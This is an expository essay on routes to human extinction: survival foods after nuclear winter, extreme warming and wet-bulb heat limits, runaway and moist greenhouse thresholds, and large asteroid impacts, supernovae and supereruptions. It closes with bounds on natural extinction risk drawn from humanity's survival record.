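David Denkenberger, an engineer, has spent more than a decade studying how to feed people if a nuclear war or an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs blocks much of the sunlight. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), he and Joshua Pearce argue that humanity could feed itself for five years with almost no ordinary farming. Mushrooms can grow on dead trees, and some bacteria can turn natural gas into protein. Factories could also make sugar from wood, and farmers could grow cold-tolerant crops in the tropics.

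Seaweed looks especially promising because it grows quickly in weak light. Jehn, Denkenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Seaweed as a resilient food solution after a nuclear war*, simulated its growth in the tropical oceans after the largest war. They found that within 9 to 14 months, seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of global food demand. Much of this would have to be used as animal feed or fuel, since seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat in large amounts.

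It is doubtful that anyone could expand these foods fast enough to save billions of people. That would require working factories, ships and governments in the first months after a war, and Xia and colleagues think it would be hard to make the changes in time for the second year. Preventing extinction would take much less. A few thousand people in a coastal town could farm seaweed with ropes and small boats, without help from abroad.

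### A second disaster

A nuclear war might still lead to extinction by leaving humanity too weak to survive a second catastrophe. But if a billion people survived the famine, the second catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.99% of them to leave 80,000, the upper end of Rodriguez's range for the turning point.

Governments fighting a nuclear war might also use biological weapons, and few laboratories would be left to develop a vaccine. People who had already eaten their emergency stores could not shut themselves away again. The winter might also leave most survivors in a few mild regions, exposed to the same epidemics and droughts. On the other hand, an infection would spread more slowly without air travel. A war followed by an engineered pandemic is therefore more dangerous than either alone, but to cause extinction, the pandemic would still need to reach scattered groups of survivors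 and kill almost all of them.

### Doomsday bombs

During the Cold War, some scientists considered whether a state could build a weapon designed to kill everyone. In a radio discussion in February 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American atomic bomb project, warned that the arms race could lead to hydrogen bombs made to spread enough radioactive dust to end human life. Unlike ordinary fallout, this dust would stay dangerous for years, so people could not survive by waiting in a cellar for two weeks.

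The chemist James Arnold examined the idea later that year in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He found that building such a weapon would take an enormous effort, and he doubted that the dust would spread evenly enough to kill everybody. Winds and rain would leave some places with much less of it than others.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. In theory it would be the perfect deterrent, but Kahn argued that no government should want one, because a fault or misjudgement would kill everyone, including its own people. There is no public evidence that any state has built one.

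## Extreme warming and the limits of a habitable Earth

Smoke from a nuclear war would clear within about ten years, but carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning fossil fuels stays in the air for centuries, and some of it for many thousands of years. The warming affects the whole planet, and nobody could wait it out on stored food. Still, several degrees of warming could ruin harvests, flood coastal cities and kill hundreds of millions of people while leaving large regions habitable. To cause extinction on its own, warming would have to leave no place where even a few thousand people could keep cool and grow food.

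### The warming now expected

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) reports every year on how far countries' climate pledges fall short of the goals they agreed in Paris in 2015. Its October 2026 report, described in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), projects 2.6°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100 if countries keep their latest pledges in full, and 2.8°C if they only continue their present policies.

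Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2, close to their highest level ever. But they are growing more slowly than they used to. Growth averaged 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and has averaged 0.8% since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

UNEP's figures are central estimates, and the climate could respond more strongly than expected. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gave a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C for a similar path of emissions. Warming would also continue after 2100 if emissions did, so the most extreme cases lie in later centuries.

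### Wet-bulb temperature and the 35°C limit

People cool themselves by sweating, which works badly in humid air. Wet-bulb temperature, which reflects both heat and humidity, is the reading on a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth and exposed to moving air. Water evaporating from the cloth cools the bulb, and cools it more in dry air. Air at 50°C with 5% relative humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of only about 21°C, while air at 34°C with 95% humidity reaches about 33°C.

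Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, used this measure to look for a limit that people could not overcome by getting used to heat. A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat. Its core stays near 37°C, and the skin has to be cooler, normally 35°C or less, for heat to flow outwards. If the wet-bulb temperature is above 35°C, even wet skin in a strong wind cannot lose heat to the air. The core then warms, which people can endure for only a few hours.

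Sherwood and Huber estimated how much global warming would push places past this limit. In weather data for 1999 to 2008, the highest wet-bulb temperature anywhere was about 31°C, and the most common yearly peak was 26 to 27°C. In their simulations of warmer climates, these peaks rose by about 0.75°C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the poles. Roughly 7°C of global warming would raise wet-bulb temperatures by 5°C, taking the worst places past 35°C. Warming of 11 to 12°C would raise the most common peak by 8.5°C, to 35°C, and the places where most people live today would then cross the limit. These warming figures are measured from around 2000, so almost a degree must be added to compare them with UNEP's.

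Some places are closer to the limit than this suggests. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* (Powis, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) cites records from 21 weather stations that have already reached 35°C. It also cites later climate models in which parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia cross the limit in some years after only 3 to 4°C of global warming.

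People may still be able to live in a place that crosses the limit for a few days a year, by going into an air-conditioned room or a deep cellar. Sherwood and Huber doubt that air conditioning could protect most of humanity. Billions of people could not afford it, it would not help livestock or outdoor workers, and a power cut could be fatal. These are strong reasons to expect mass deaths, but a small group would only need somewhere cool to wait until the heat passed.

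### Lower limits in the laboratory

The 35°C limit applies to a naked, soaking wet person resting in the shade in gale-force wind. To find more realistic limits, researchers at Pennsylvania State University put volunteers in a chamber and gradually raised the temperature or humidity until their bodies could no longer keep a steady temperature. Daniel Vecellio and colleagues found that young, healthy adults doing very light activity reached this point at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30 to 31°C in humid air, and at 25 to 28°C in very hot, dry air. The limit is lower in dry heat because the body cannot produce sweat as fast as the air could evaporate it.

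Work by other groups supports the general pattern. Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024) calculated the limits with a separate model of the body in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* and also found that they depend on the mix of heat and humidity. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* estimates survival limits of about 26 to 34°C for young adults and 22 to 34°C for older ones.

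In *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (2023), Vecellio's group combined the measured limits with climate projections. Dangerous humid heat remained rare if warming stayed below 2°C, but exposure rose sharply at 3°C. Between 1970 and 2020, about 4% of the weather stations that Powis and colleagues examined recorded at least one six-hour period beyond the measured limits, long enough that healthy people without a way to cool down could die. Heat also kills vulnerable people well below these limits. The European heatwave of 2003 caused deaths at wet-bulb temperatures under 28°C, according to *The existential risk space of climate change*.

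The lower limits mean that moderate warming is much more dangerous. If 31°C is the true limit in humid places, Sherwood and Huber's method implies that the most common yearly peak would reach it after about 6°C of global warming, instead of 11 to 12°C. But people already live in places that have crossed the measured limits, so crossing them for some hours a year does not empty a region. The coolest parts of the world are also far below both limits.

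### Mountains, polar land and the hothouse past

In a simulation that Sherwood and Huber consider equivalent to about 10°C of warming, several regions exceeded the 35°C wet-bulb limit every year. Humid heat in Siberia was worse than anywhere in the tropics today, yet much of the far north stayed below the limit. Sherwood and Huber estimate that heat stress would make nearly half of today's habitable land uninhabitable. Most high and polar land would remain habitable.

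High ground is cooler because air expands and cools as it rises. Humid air cools more slowly than dry air, since water vapour releases heat when it condenses, but even a drop of 3.5°C per kilometre would make a plateau at 4,000 metres 14°C cooler than the coast. Millions of people already live at about that height in the Andes and Tibet. Air at high latitudes is already much cooler. In a place where the yearly wet-bulb peak is 15°C, which is roughly typical of Iceland, that peak would have to rise by 20°C to reach the limit.

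The geological record also suggests that cool places would remain. Judd and colleagues (2024) estimate that Earth's average surface temperature ranged from 11 to 36°C over the past 485 million years, compared with about 15°C today. Around 50 million years ago, when the world was perhaps 10°C warmer than now, alligators and tortoises lived on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic. Sherwood and Huber estimate that the tropics were then only 5 to 6°C warmer than today, with wet-bulb temperatures of up to 36°C in the worst places and yearly peaks of 32 to 33°C in most. Those temperatures would have allowed mammals to survive across most of the world, as they did. Many were much smaller than their later relatives, perhaps because small bodies lose heat more easily.

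Even earlier, about 90 million years ago, a rainforest grew within 1,000 km of the South Pole. Klages and colleagues (2020) estimated that the average temperature there was about 12°C, similar to northern France today, and that the air contained 1,120 to 1,680 parts per million (ppm) of CO2, compared with about 430 ppm now. *The body temperature of Tyrannosaurus rex* reports simulations of the slightly cooler climate at the end of the dinosaurs' era, in which wet-bulb temperatures never passed 35°C.

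About 250 million years ago, after the largest known mass extinction, the sea near the equator may have reached 40°C, and fish and land vertebrates became rare or absent in much of the tropics (Sun et al., 2012). Animals still lived closer to the poles.

Fossils cannot show that people could farm in such climates. Much polar soil is thin, and months of winter darkness would limit what could grow. Wild species also had much longer to adapt than modern warming would allow. But people can move crops and breed new varieties, and 10°C of warming would probably take centuries, giving them several generations to move.

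### The runaway greenhouse

Heat could make even the poles uninhabitable if Earth entered a runaway greenhouse, a state in which the surface keeps warming until the oceans evaporate. Venus probably went through this early in its history. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, expect it to happen to Earth in about two billion years, as the sun grows brighter.

A planet's temperature is stable when the planet sends as much energy to space as it absorbs from the sun. Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre. If the surface warms, it normally gives off more heat, which cools it again. Extra CO2 makes it harder for heat to escape, so the surface has to become warmer before the planet again sends out 240 watts per square metre.

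Water vapour can stop this adjustment. A hotter ocean puts more vapour into the air, where it absorbs heat from below. Once there is enough vapour, only the upper layers of the atmosphere can radiate directly to space. Their temperature depends on how water vapour condenses, and it hardly changes when the surface gets hotter. Further warming evaporates more water and thickens the atmosphere underneath. The planet therefore cannot radiate more than about 300 watts per square metre, however hot the surface becomes.

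If Earth absorbed more than that, it could not get rid of the excess until the surface warmed to about 1,100°C, which would kill all life. At that temperature, the surface would glow at shorter wavelengths that water vapour absorbs poorly, so the energy could escape again.

Adding CO2 does not directly increase the sunlight that Earth absorbs, so in this simple picture it cannot push the planet over the limit. Goldblatt and Watson considered whether a darker Earth could absorb enough sunlight to do so. Earth now reflects 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. To approach the lowest estimate of the limit, it would have to reflect only 16%, which means absorbing about 45 more watts per square metre. Replacing all land with darker ocean would add 5 watts per square metre, and removing every low cloud would add 25. They thought a runaway was unlikely to be possible even in principle, but would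 not rule it out because nobody understands clouds and humidity well in such a hot atmosphere.

They were responding partly to the climate scientist James Hansen, who had written in 2009 that burning all conventional fossil fuels and the tar sands would certainly cause a runaway greenhouse effect. By 2013 Hansen and his colleagues had weakened this claim, calculating that burning all fossil fuels could warm the world by 16°C and make most of it uninhabitable.

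In 2013, Goldblatt and other colleagues used newer data on how water vapour absorbs light and found that a runaway greenhouse might be possible after all, at about 100 times today's CO2. Ramirez and colleagues (2014) repeated the calculation with similar data and a more consistent method, and found that no amount of added CO2 could cause one. They also found that high clouds did not trap enough heat to start a runaway, even with no low clouds to reflect sunlight.

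### The moist greenhouse

A less extreme state, the moist greenhouse, would be enough to kill people. The oceans remain, but water vapour makes up a large share of the air and reaches the stratosphere, which is normally very dry because a cold layer about 10 to 17 km up freezes most of the water out of rising air. In a warmer world this layer moves higher, where the air is thinner, and vapour makes up a larger fraction of the air that passes through it. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that raising the average surface temperature from 17 to 57°C would multiply the water in the stratosphere by 21. Chemical reactions could then destroy the ozone layer. The planet would also lose its water to space over hundreds of millions of years, but people would have died of the heat long before.

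Earth could enter this state without passing the radiation limit, so enough CO2 could cause it. Goldblatt and Watson cite a 1986 calculation by Kasting and Ackerman that it would take more than 10,000 ppm, over 20 times today's concentration.

Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016) found a much lower threshold. They used a three-dimensional model, in which winds and clouds can change, whereas earlier calculations had treated the atmosphere as a single average column of air. At about 1,520 ppm of CO2, changes in the clouds amplified the warming and the climate jumped to a state in which the sea surface averaged more than 57°C. At some CO2 levels both the cool and the hot states were stable, so removing the extra CO2 might not bring the old climate back.

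If this could happen on Earth, it would be a plausible route to extinction. However, the planet in the model was entirely covered by water and had no sea ice, which made it warmer than Earth from the start. Earth's past is also evidence against such a low threshold. CO2 was probably near 1,500 ppm when the Antarctic rainforest grew, and the climate did not jump to an average of 57°C. The comparison is imperfect because the sun was about 1% dimmer then, but that difference affects temperature less than one doubling of CO2 does.

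### How much carbon it would take

People could cause these changes only if the available fossil fuel would release enough CO2. Raising the atmospheric concentration by 1 ppm takes about 7.8 billion tonnes of CO2. McGlade and Ekins (2015) estimated that burning all fossil fuel reserves, the deposits that are profitable to extract now, would release about 2,900 billion tonnes. They estimated about 11,000 billion tonnes for all resources, which also include deposits that might become worth extracting later.

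The table starts from today's 430 ppm and counts only the CO2 that would have to stay in the air. It includes the break-up of low clouds, which Schneider, Kaul and Pressel (2019) simulated.

| Change | CO2 in the air | Extra CO2 needed (billion tonnes) | Compared with all fossil resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low clouds break up (Schneider and colleagues) | 1,300 ppm | 6,800 | 0.6 times |
| Moist greenhouse on a water planet (Popp and colleagues) | 1,520 ppm | 8,500 | 0.8 times |
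| Moist greenhouse (Kasting and Ackerman) | 10,000 ppm | 75,000 | 7 times |
| Runaway greenhouse (Goldblatt's 2013 model, which Ramirez disputes) | about 40,000 ppm | 310,000 | 28 times |

Oceans and plants now absorb about half of the CO2 that people emit. If that continued, people would have to emit twice the amounts shown, and even the break-up of low clouds would take more fossil fuel than McGlade and Ekins think exists. But the oceans would absorb a smaller share as they warmed and became more acidic, and estimates of the total fossil fuel supply vary. Sherwood and Huber use an estimate in which burning all of it would raise the CO2 concentration to about 1,900 ppm by 2300, or 2.75 doublings of the pre-industrial level.

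Humanity could therefore conceivably reach the lower two thresholds by burning nearly all the fossil fuel it could find over the next few centuries, but it could not reach 10,000 ppm this way. Even if all of 2025's greenhouse gas emissions had been CO2 and all of it stayed in the air, reaching that level at the same yearly rate would take almost 1,300 years, and the fuel would run out long before then. These conclusions don't cover the deliberate release of gases far more potent than CO2.

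### Cloud break-up and climate sensitivity

Large sheets of low cloud, called stratocumulus, cover about a fifth of the tropical and subtropical oceans and reflect much of the sunlight that hits them. The cloud tops cool by radiating heat upwards. The cooled air sinks and stirs the air below, bringing up moisture from the sea that sustains the cloud. Extra CO2 and water vapour above the clouds send heat back down, so the tops cool less and the stirring weakens.

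Most climate models are too coarse to simulate this process, so Schneider and colleagues modelled a small patch of ocean in fine detail. Between about 1,200 and 1,300 ppm of CO2, the sheet broke into scattered clouds. The team estimated that this breakup would warm the world by about 8°C on top of the warming from the CO2 itself. The sheet did not form again until the concentration had fallen well below the level at which it had broken up.

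The result depends on how the researchers connected their small patch to the rest of the climate, which they represented very simply. They also suggest that the same process may have helped cause past hothouse climates. If so, the mammals and forests of that time survived it, and it does not add a new danger to those climates.

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from each doubling of CO2, is the other large uncertainty. The warming is roughly:

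warming = *S* × log2(*C* / 280)

Here *S* is the climate sensitivity and *C* is the CO2 concentration in ppm, which was about 280 in pre-industrial times. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate of *S* was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. At 1,300 ppm, the equation gives 6.6°C of warming if *S* is 3°C and 8.9°C if it is 4°C. Cloud break-up would then raise the totals to about 15 and 17°C.

Sherwood and Huber's method implies that after 15°C of warming, the wet-bulb temperature at low altitude would typically peak at around 37°C each year. Most of the places where people now live would be deadly outdoors for at least part of the year, and farming would fail across much of the world. This would probably be the worst disaster in human history. Survivors would have to live in mountains or near the poles, where many places would still be cool enough for the human body to tolerate.

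### The dispute over the worst cases

Several writers who rank threats to humanity have concluded that warming is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe, a category that includes outcomes short of extinction, at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill finds it hard to see how even 7 to 10°C of warming could directly cause civilisation to collapse. John Halstead, who researched climate change for that book, built several models of direct extinction in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe was also about 1 in 100,000, with an upper limit near 1 in 1,000.

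MacAskill also wrote that 15°C of warming would not exceed the lethal limits of crops in most regions. Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, asked several climate and ecology researchers about the claim for an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and they strongly disagreed. A crop can fail well below the temperature that kills the plant, for example when heat damages its pollen or when pests and drought spread. This objection weakens MacAskill's case against a collapse of civilisation more than his case against extinction, which requires only that crops grow somewhere.

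In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases of climate change. They note that IPCC reports contain relatively little about warming of 3°C or more, given how likely it is. Climate change played a part in all five of the largest mass extinctions and in the fall of some past societies. Kemp and colleagues do not predict human extinction, but they want research into how warming could cause mass deaths and whether it could set off a chain of other disasters.

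They worry mostly about the indirect effects of warming. It might provoke wars, spread disease, or damage food supplies and economies in many countries at once. It could also leave humanity less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. In one of their examples, about two billion people could be living by 2070 in areas where the average yearly temperature exceeds 29°C, compared with 30 million today. Those areas would include parts of two nuclear-armed states and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

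Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied that such risks "should be neither understated nor overstated". They accepted that extreme outcomes deserve study but argued that researchers had not neglected them, because much research on climate impacts already assumes very high emissions. They considered those emissions implausible, including the ones behind the figure of two billion people. Kemp's group answered that high emissions are not the only way to reach high warming, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected. Two legal scholars, Ruhl and Craig, were more sympathetic and discussed how governments could use extreme scenarios to plan.

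UNEP's latest projections support Burgess and colleagues on emissions, at least for this century, because the 2.8°C of warming projected under present policies is far below the level at which heat would make whole continents uninhabitable. Kemp's group has the better argument on research, because a low estimate of warming's indirect risks means little if hardly anyone has studied how they could arise.

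How much these routes add to the chance of extinction depends on which other hazards warming makes more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warming raised the chance of a large nuclear war this century from 10% to 15%, and that 1 in 10,000 such wars ended in extinction. Warming would then add 0.05 × 0.0001, or 1 in 200,000, to the total risk through nuclear war. If it also raised the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic by one percentage point, and 1 in 100 such pandemics ended in extinction, that would add 1 in 10,000, which is 20 times as much.

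## Asteroid impacts and supereruptions

An asteroid impact or a giant volcanic eruption could darken the sky for years, much as smoke from a nuclear war might. The largest impacts would also heat the whole surface of the planet. The damage from an impact depends mainly on its energy, ½*mv*², where *m* is the object's mass and *v* is its speed. Mass grows with the cube of the width, so at the same speed and density, an asteroid 100 km across carries a million times the energy of a 1 km asteroid.

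### Impacts of 1 km and 10 km

An asteroid at least 1 km across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, according to figures collected in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). Such an impact would devastate a region, and its dust might damage harvests elsewhere for a season or more. Some researchers think the worldwide effects would be too small to count as a global catastrophe. Our ancestors survived the Eltanin impact about two million years ago. *The map of impact risks and asteroid defense*, a forum post, attributes that impact to an object 1 to 4 km across. Most people today would survive a similar impact without a refuge, unless a government mistook it for a nuclear attack and retaliated.

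The object that hit Chicxulub, in Mexico, 66 million years ago was 10 to 20 km across. It released about 6 × 10^23 joules, more than 300,000 times the combined energy of all atmospheric nuclear tests. Rock thrown from the crater glowed as it re-entered the atmosphere all over the world. The geophysicist Norman Sleep, in *Asteroid impacts*, compares the heat at ground level to an oven grill. The heat lasted about an hour in any one place, so animals could survive it in burrows or under water.

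The cold and darkness that followed lasted much longer. Sleep estimates that rock dust stayed in the air for about a year and sulphate for about ten, and that photosynthesis stopped. The planetary scientist Kevin Zahnle, in *Climatic Effect of Impacts on the Ocean*, also attributes most of the damage to the cold and darkness. About 75% of species died out. The only land animals heavier than 25 kg to survive were a few cold-blooded species, but about 90% of bony fish species survived.

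Few land animals heavier than 25 kg survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Most adults weigh well over that, but people, unlike dinosaurs, store food. They could live on supplies at first and then on foods that need little sunlight. The crew of a submarine refitted to carry five years of food could also avoid the heat and the worst of the darkness. Ord sees a serious risk of extinction from an impact this large, while Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, thinks some safe places would remain. Billions of people would probably starve, but Salotti's view fits better with the number of people who have stored food or could catch fish.

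### Impacts of about 100 km

Salotti uses an asteroid 100 km across, moving at 30 km per second, as his reference case for human extinction. It would leave a crater more than 1,100 km wide and burn almost everything within 4,800 km. Hot rock vapour would then surround the planet, raise temperatures by several hundred degrees and boil the top layer of the sea. Dust would keep the surface dark for years or decades, and a winter lasting centuries could follow.

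Salotti argues that nowhere would be safe, not even under the sea. Zahnle's simulation of a slightly weaker impact suggests that some places would be safe, at least at first. In the simulation, dry land melts, the sea surface heats to about 125°C, and 50 metres of seawater evaporate. But the lethal heat reaches only about 10 metres into the ground, and the deep ocean stays cool beneath 70 metres of hot, salty water.

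People in a deep mine or a submarine might therefore survive the impact, but they would have to stay there for years. Sleep estimates that even a 70 km object would turn the atmosphere into a pressure cooker for 25 years, five times as long as the refitted submarine's supplies would last. The darkness and cold might last longer still.

Survivors would need an underground settlement that could run for generations. Salotti thinks it might need several thousand people, geothermal power, artificial light for crops and the industry to make spare parts. If a pump near the surface failed, it might be too hot outside for anyone to replace it. He considers extinction highly probable but not certain. Since nobody has built such a settlement, an impact without warning would probably kill everyone.

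Microbes have survived impacts approaching this size. *Effect of a Giant Meteorite Impact on Paleoarchean Surface Environments and Life* (2024) describes an impact more than three billion years ago that evaporated part of the ocean and may have darkened the world for decades. Zahnle (2015), in *Environmental Consequences of Big Nasty Impacts on the Early Earth*, estimates that about ten impacts larger than Chicxulub happened between 3.5 and 2.5 billion years ago.

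### How large an object would boil the oceans

Citron and Stewart (2022), in *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth*, put the energy needed to vaporise the oceans at 5 × 10^27 joules. Salotti's 100 km asteroid has a density of 2,000 kg per cubic metre and therefore a mass of about 1.05 × 10^18 kg. At 30,000 metres per second, its energy is:

½ × (1.05 × 10^18) × (3 × 10^4)^2 ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 joules

This is less than a tenth of what is needed. An object about 220 km across with the same speed and density would have enough energy, but only if all that energy went into the water. In a real impact, much of it heats the rock below or escapes to space.

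Published estimates of the necessary size differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about this loss. In 1989 Sleep, Zahnle and two colleagues assumed that a quarter to a half of the energy would go into evaporating the ocean. Citron and Stewart report that, on that assumption, an object 350 to 440 km across would be enough. Sleep later rounded the figure to about 500 km. Citron and Stewart simulated larger impacts in three dimensions and found that only 1% to 21% of the energy ended up in the hot atmosphere that would boil the sea. Extending their results to smaller objects, they estimated a minimum of about 710 km, or 860 km if half the atmosphere's heat escaped to space.

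Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, give a much lower threshold of 1.7 × 10^18 kg, which is about 120 km across at Salotti's density. They asked what would kill all life, including tardigrades, tiny animals that can briefly survive extreme heat. Their figure of 5.6 × 10^26 joules is only enough to heat the oceans by 100°C, and turning the water to steam takes about nine times as much energy. They also assumed that no energy was lost, so their threshold is a deliberately cautious lower bound.

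An impact that boiled the oceans would leave no usable refuge. The rock vapour would take months to rain out, and Sleep calculates that rain would then fall for a few thousand years as the steam turned back into seas. Heat would reach about a kilometre into the ground, though heat-loving microbes could survive deeper. Melting the planet's entire surface would take an object 2,000 to 2,700 km across.

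Sloan and colleagues count 19 known asteroids above their threshold, including Vesta and Pallas, as well as a few dwarf planets. Citron and Stewart estimate that Vesta and Pallas are too small to boil the oceans, which leaves Ceres, about 940 km across, and the larger dwarf planets beyond Neptune. None of these objects crosses Earth's orbit.

Astronomers call an asteroid "near-Earth" if its orbit brings it within 1.3 times Earth's distance from the sun. Salotti lists four that are more than 10 km across. The largest, Ganymed, is 35 km across. At the speed and density used above, it would carry about 1/250 of the energy needed to vaporise the oceans.

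### The odds of a large impact

The long-run average overstates the danger in the next century, because astronomers have found most large asteroids near Earth and calculated their orbits. Ord reports that they have found about 95% of those between 1 and 10 km across. The average chance of an impact by an asteroid of this size is 1 in 6,000 per century, but only the undiscovered 5% could surprise us, so the chance for the next century is about 1 in 120,000.

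| Object | Average chance per century | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 1 to 10 km (Ord) | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Asteroid over 10 km (Ord) | 1 in 1.5 million | Below 1 in 150 million |
| Asteroid of about 100 km (Salotti) | About 1 in 300 million | Below 1 in 140 billion |
| Comet of about 100 km (Salotti) | About 1 in 450 billion | About 1 in 450 billion |

The averages are uncertain. *The map of impact risks and asteroid defense* puts the chance of a 10 km impact at 1 in 300,000 per century, five times Ord's average, but it relies on the past frequency of impacts rather than survey findings.

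Comets from the outer solar system are harder to rule out because they spend most of their time too far away to see. Salotti estimates that about 1.5 giant comets have orbits that cross Earth's, that each returns every 165,000 years, and that each visit carries a 2.4 in a billion chance of a collision. The chance per century is then:

1.5 × (100 / 165,000) × (2.4 × 10^−9) ≈ 2.2 × 10^−12

Salotti warns that his results could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. We would have at most about six years' warning of a giant comet, too little time to build large shelters, but probably centuries' warning of a giant asteroid. Even then, he doubts anyone could deflect the asteroid, though people might have time to settle on Mars.

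We have only rough estimates of how often impacts boil the oceans, extrapolated from craters. *Risks for Life on Proxima b from Sterilizing Impacts* (2020) gives about a 1% chance that such an impact has sterilised Earth in the past 4.5 billion years. Sloan and colleagues estimate a chance of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per billion years. Sleep's group thinks a few such impacts occurred when Earth was very young and the solar system contained much more debris.

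### Exploding stars

Sloan and colleagues estimate that a supernova, the explosion of a massive star, would heat the oceans by 100°C only if it happened within about 0.13 light years. The nearest star is more than four light years away, and the nearest supernova candidate is about 150 light years away. A gamma-ray burst could do the same from up to 45 light years if its narrow beam hit Earth, but Sloan and colleagues put the chance of this at about 3 in 10 billion per billion years. More distant explosions could destroy much of the ozone layer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that dangerous supernovae happen about once every 100 million years and dangerous gamma-ray bursts about once every 170 million. Sleep expects the extra ultraviolet light to last a few years and to spare seeds, roots and deeper plankton. People could stay indoors during the day and shade their crops, so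 extinction seems very unlikely.

### Toba and the danger from supereruptions

A supereruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Far from the volcano, the main danger is sulphur in the stratosphere, which forms a haze that blocks sunlight and cools the ground. The much smaller eruption of Tambora in 1815 caused crops to fail in many countries the following summer.

The most severe volcanic eruption of the past two million years occurred about 74,000 years ago at Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued that it caused a volcanic winter that nearly wiped out our species, perhaps leaving fewer than 10,000 people. If he was right, humanity survived largely by luck, and another eruption that size might drive us extinct.

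Later evidence makes this unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe sediment from Lake Malawi that shows no severe volcanic winter in East Africa, and archaeological sites in South Africa where people thrived before and after the eruption. Most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time either, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions. Some climate records average over decades, so they could miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery. But if there was a short, severe winter, it didn't kill everyone, even though people had only stone tools and were far fewer than today.

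Supereruptions are much more common than large impacts. Older research put supereruptions about 1.1 million years apart, but Rougier and colleagues (2018) estimated a gap of 17,000 years, or about a 1 in 170 chance per century. Most would be smaller than Toba. Ord puts the chance that a supereruption causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. The chance of extinction should be lower.

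Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that happen once every 20 to 30 million years, are more dangerous. Geologists have linked them to several mass extinctions. Sleep describes how lava in Siberia heated huge coal deposits about 250 million years ago, releasing enough carbon dioxide to warm the climate and make the oceans more acidic. A similar eruption could ruin farming in much of the world, but these eruptions last hundreds of thousands of years, so people could move as conditions changed.

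### What humanity's survival tells us

All these estimates could miss a natural hazard that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how high the total natural risk could be, given how long humans have already survived. If the risk of extinction is a constant *μ* per year, then:

chance of surviving *t* years = exp(−*μt*)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so we can almost certainly rule out a risk that high. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, which gives stricter limits on the risk.

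| Survival record | Risk per year is probably below | Risk per year is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (using older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 is about 1 in 8,700 per century. This is an upper limit, so the real risk could be far lower. But the survival of the genus is weaker evidence about our own species than it looks, because several human species, including the Neanderthals, died out during those two million years.

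Humanity's survival record is also subject to selection bias, because only a species that has survived can study its own record. If humans always needed 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, even if most species like ours died out much earlier.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of how a species might become able to study its own past: through one lucky step, a step that grows more likely over time, several steps in a row, or after a fixed period. In the first model, the bias never raises the limits by more than about a factor of two. Suppose that species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years but needed a million years on average to develop science. The few that developed it would typically have done so within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a history much shorter than our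 200,000 years.

The argument fails if science always takes about the same long time to develop, as in the fourth model and extreme versions of the second and third. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible. Modern behaviour such as making art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe, so its timing evidently varied a great deal. The limits also fit the extinction rates of other mammals, which this bias should affect much less.

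### Baum's objection

The survival record applies only to dangers that have not grown. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2023) argues that we can learn little from the record about how a natural disaster would affect modern civilisation. Stone Age people had no power grids to lose and did not depend on food from other continents. Baum thinks the risks of global catastrophe from natural pandemics, near-Earth objects and solar storms could all be large, but calls for more research.

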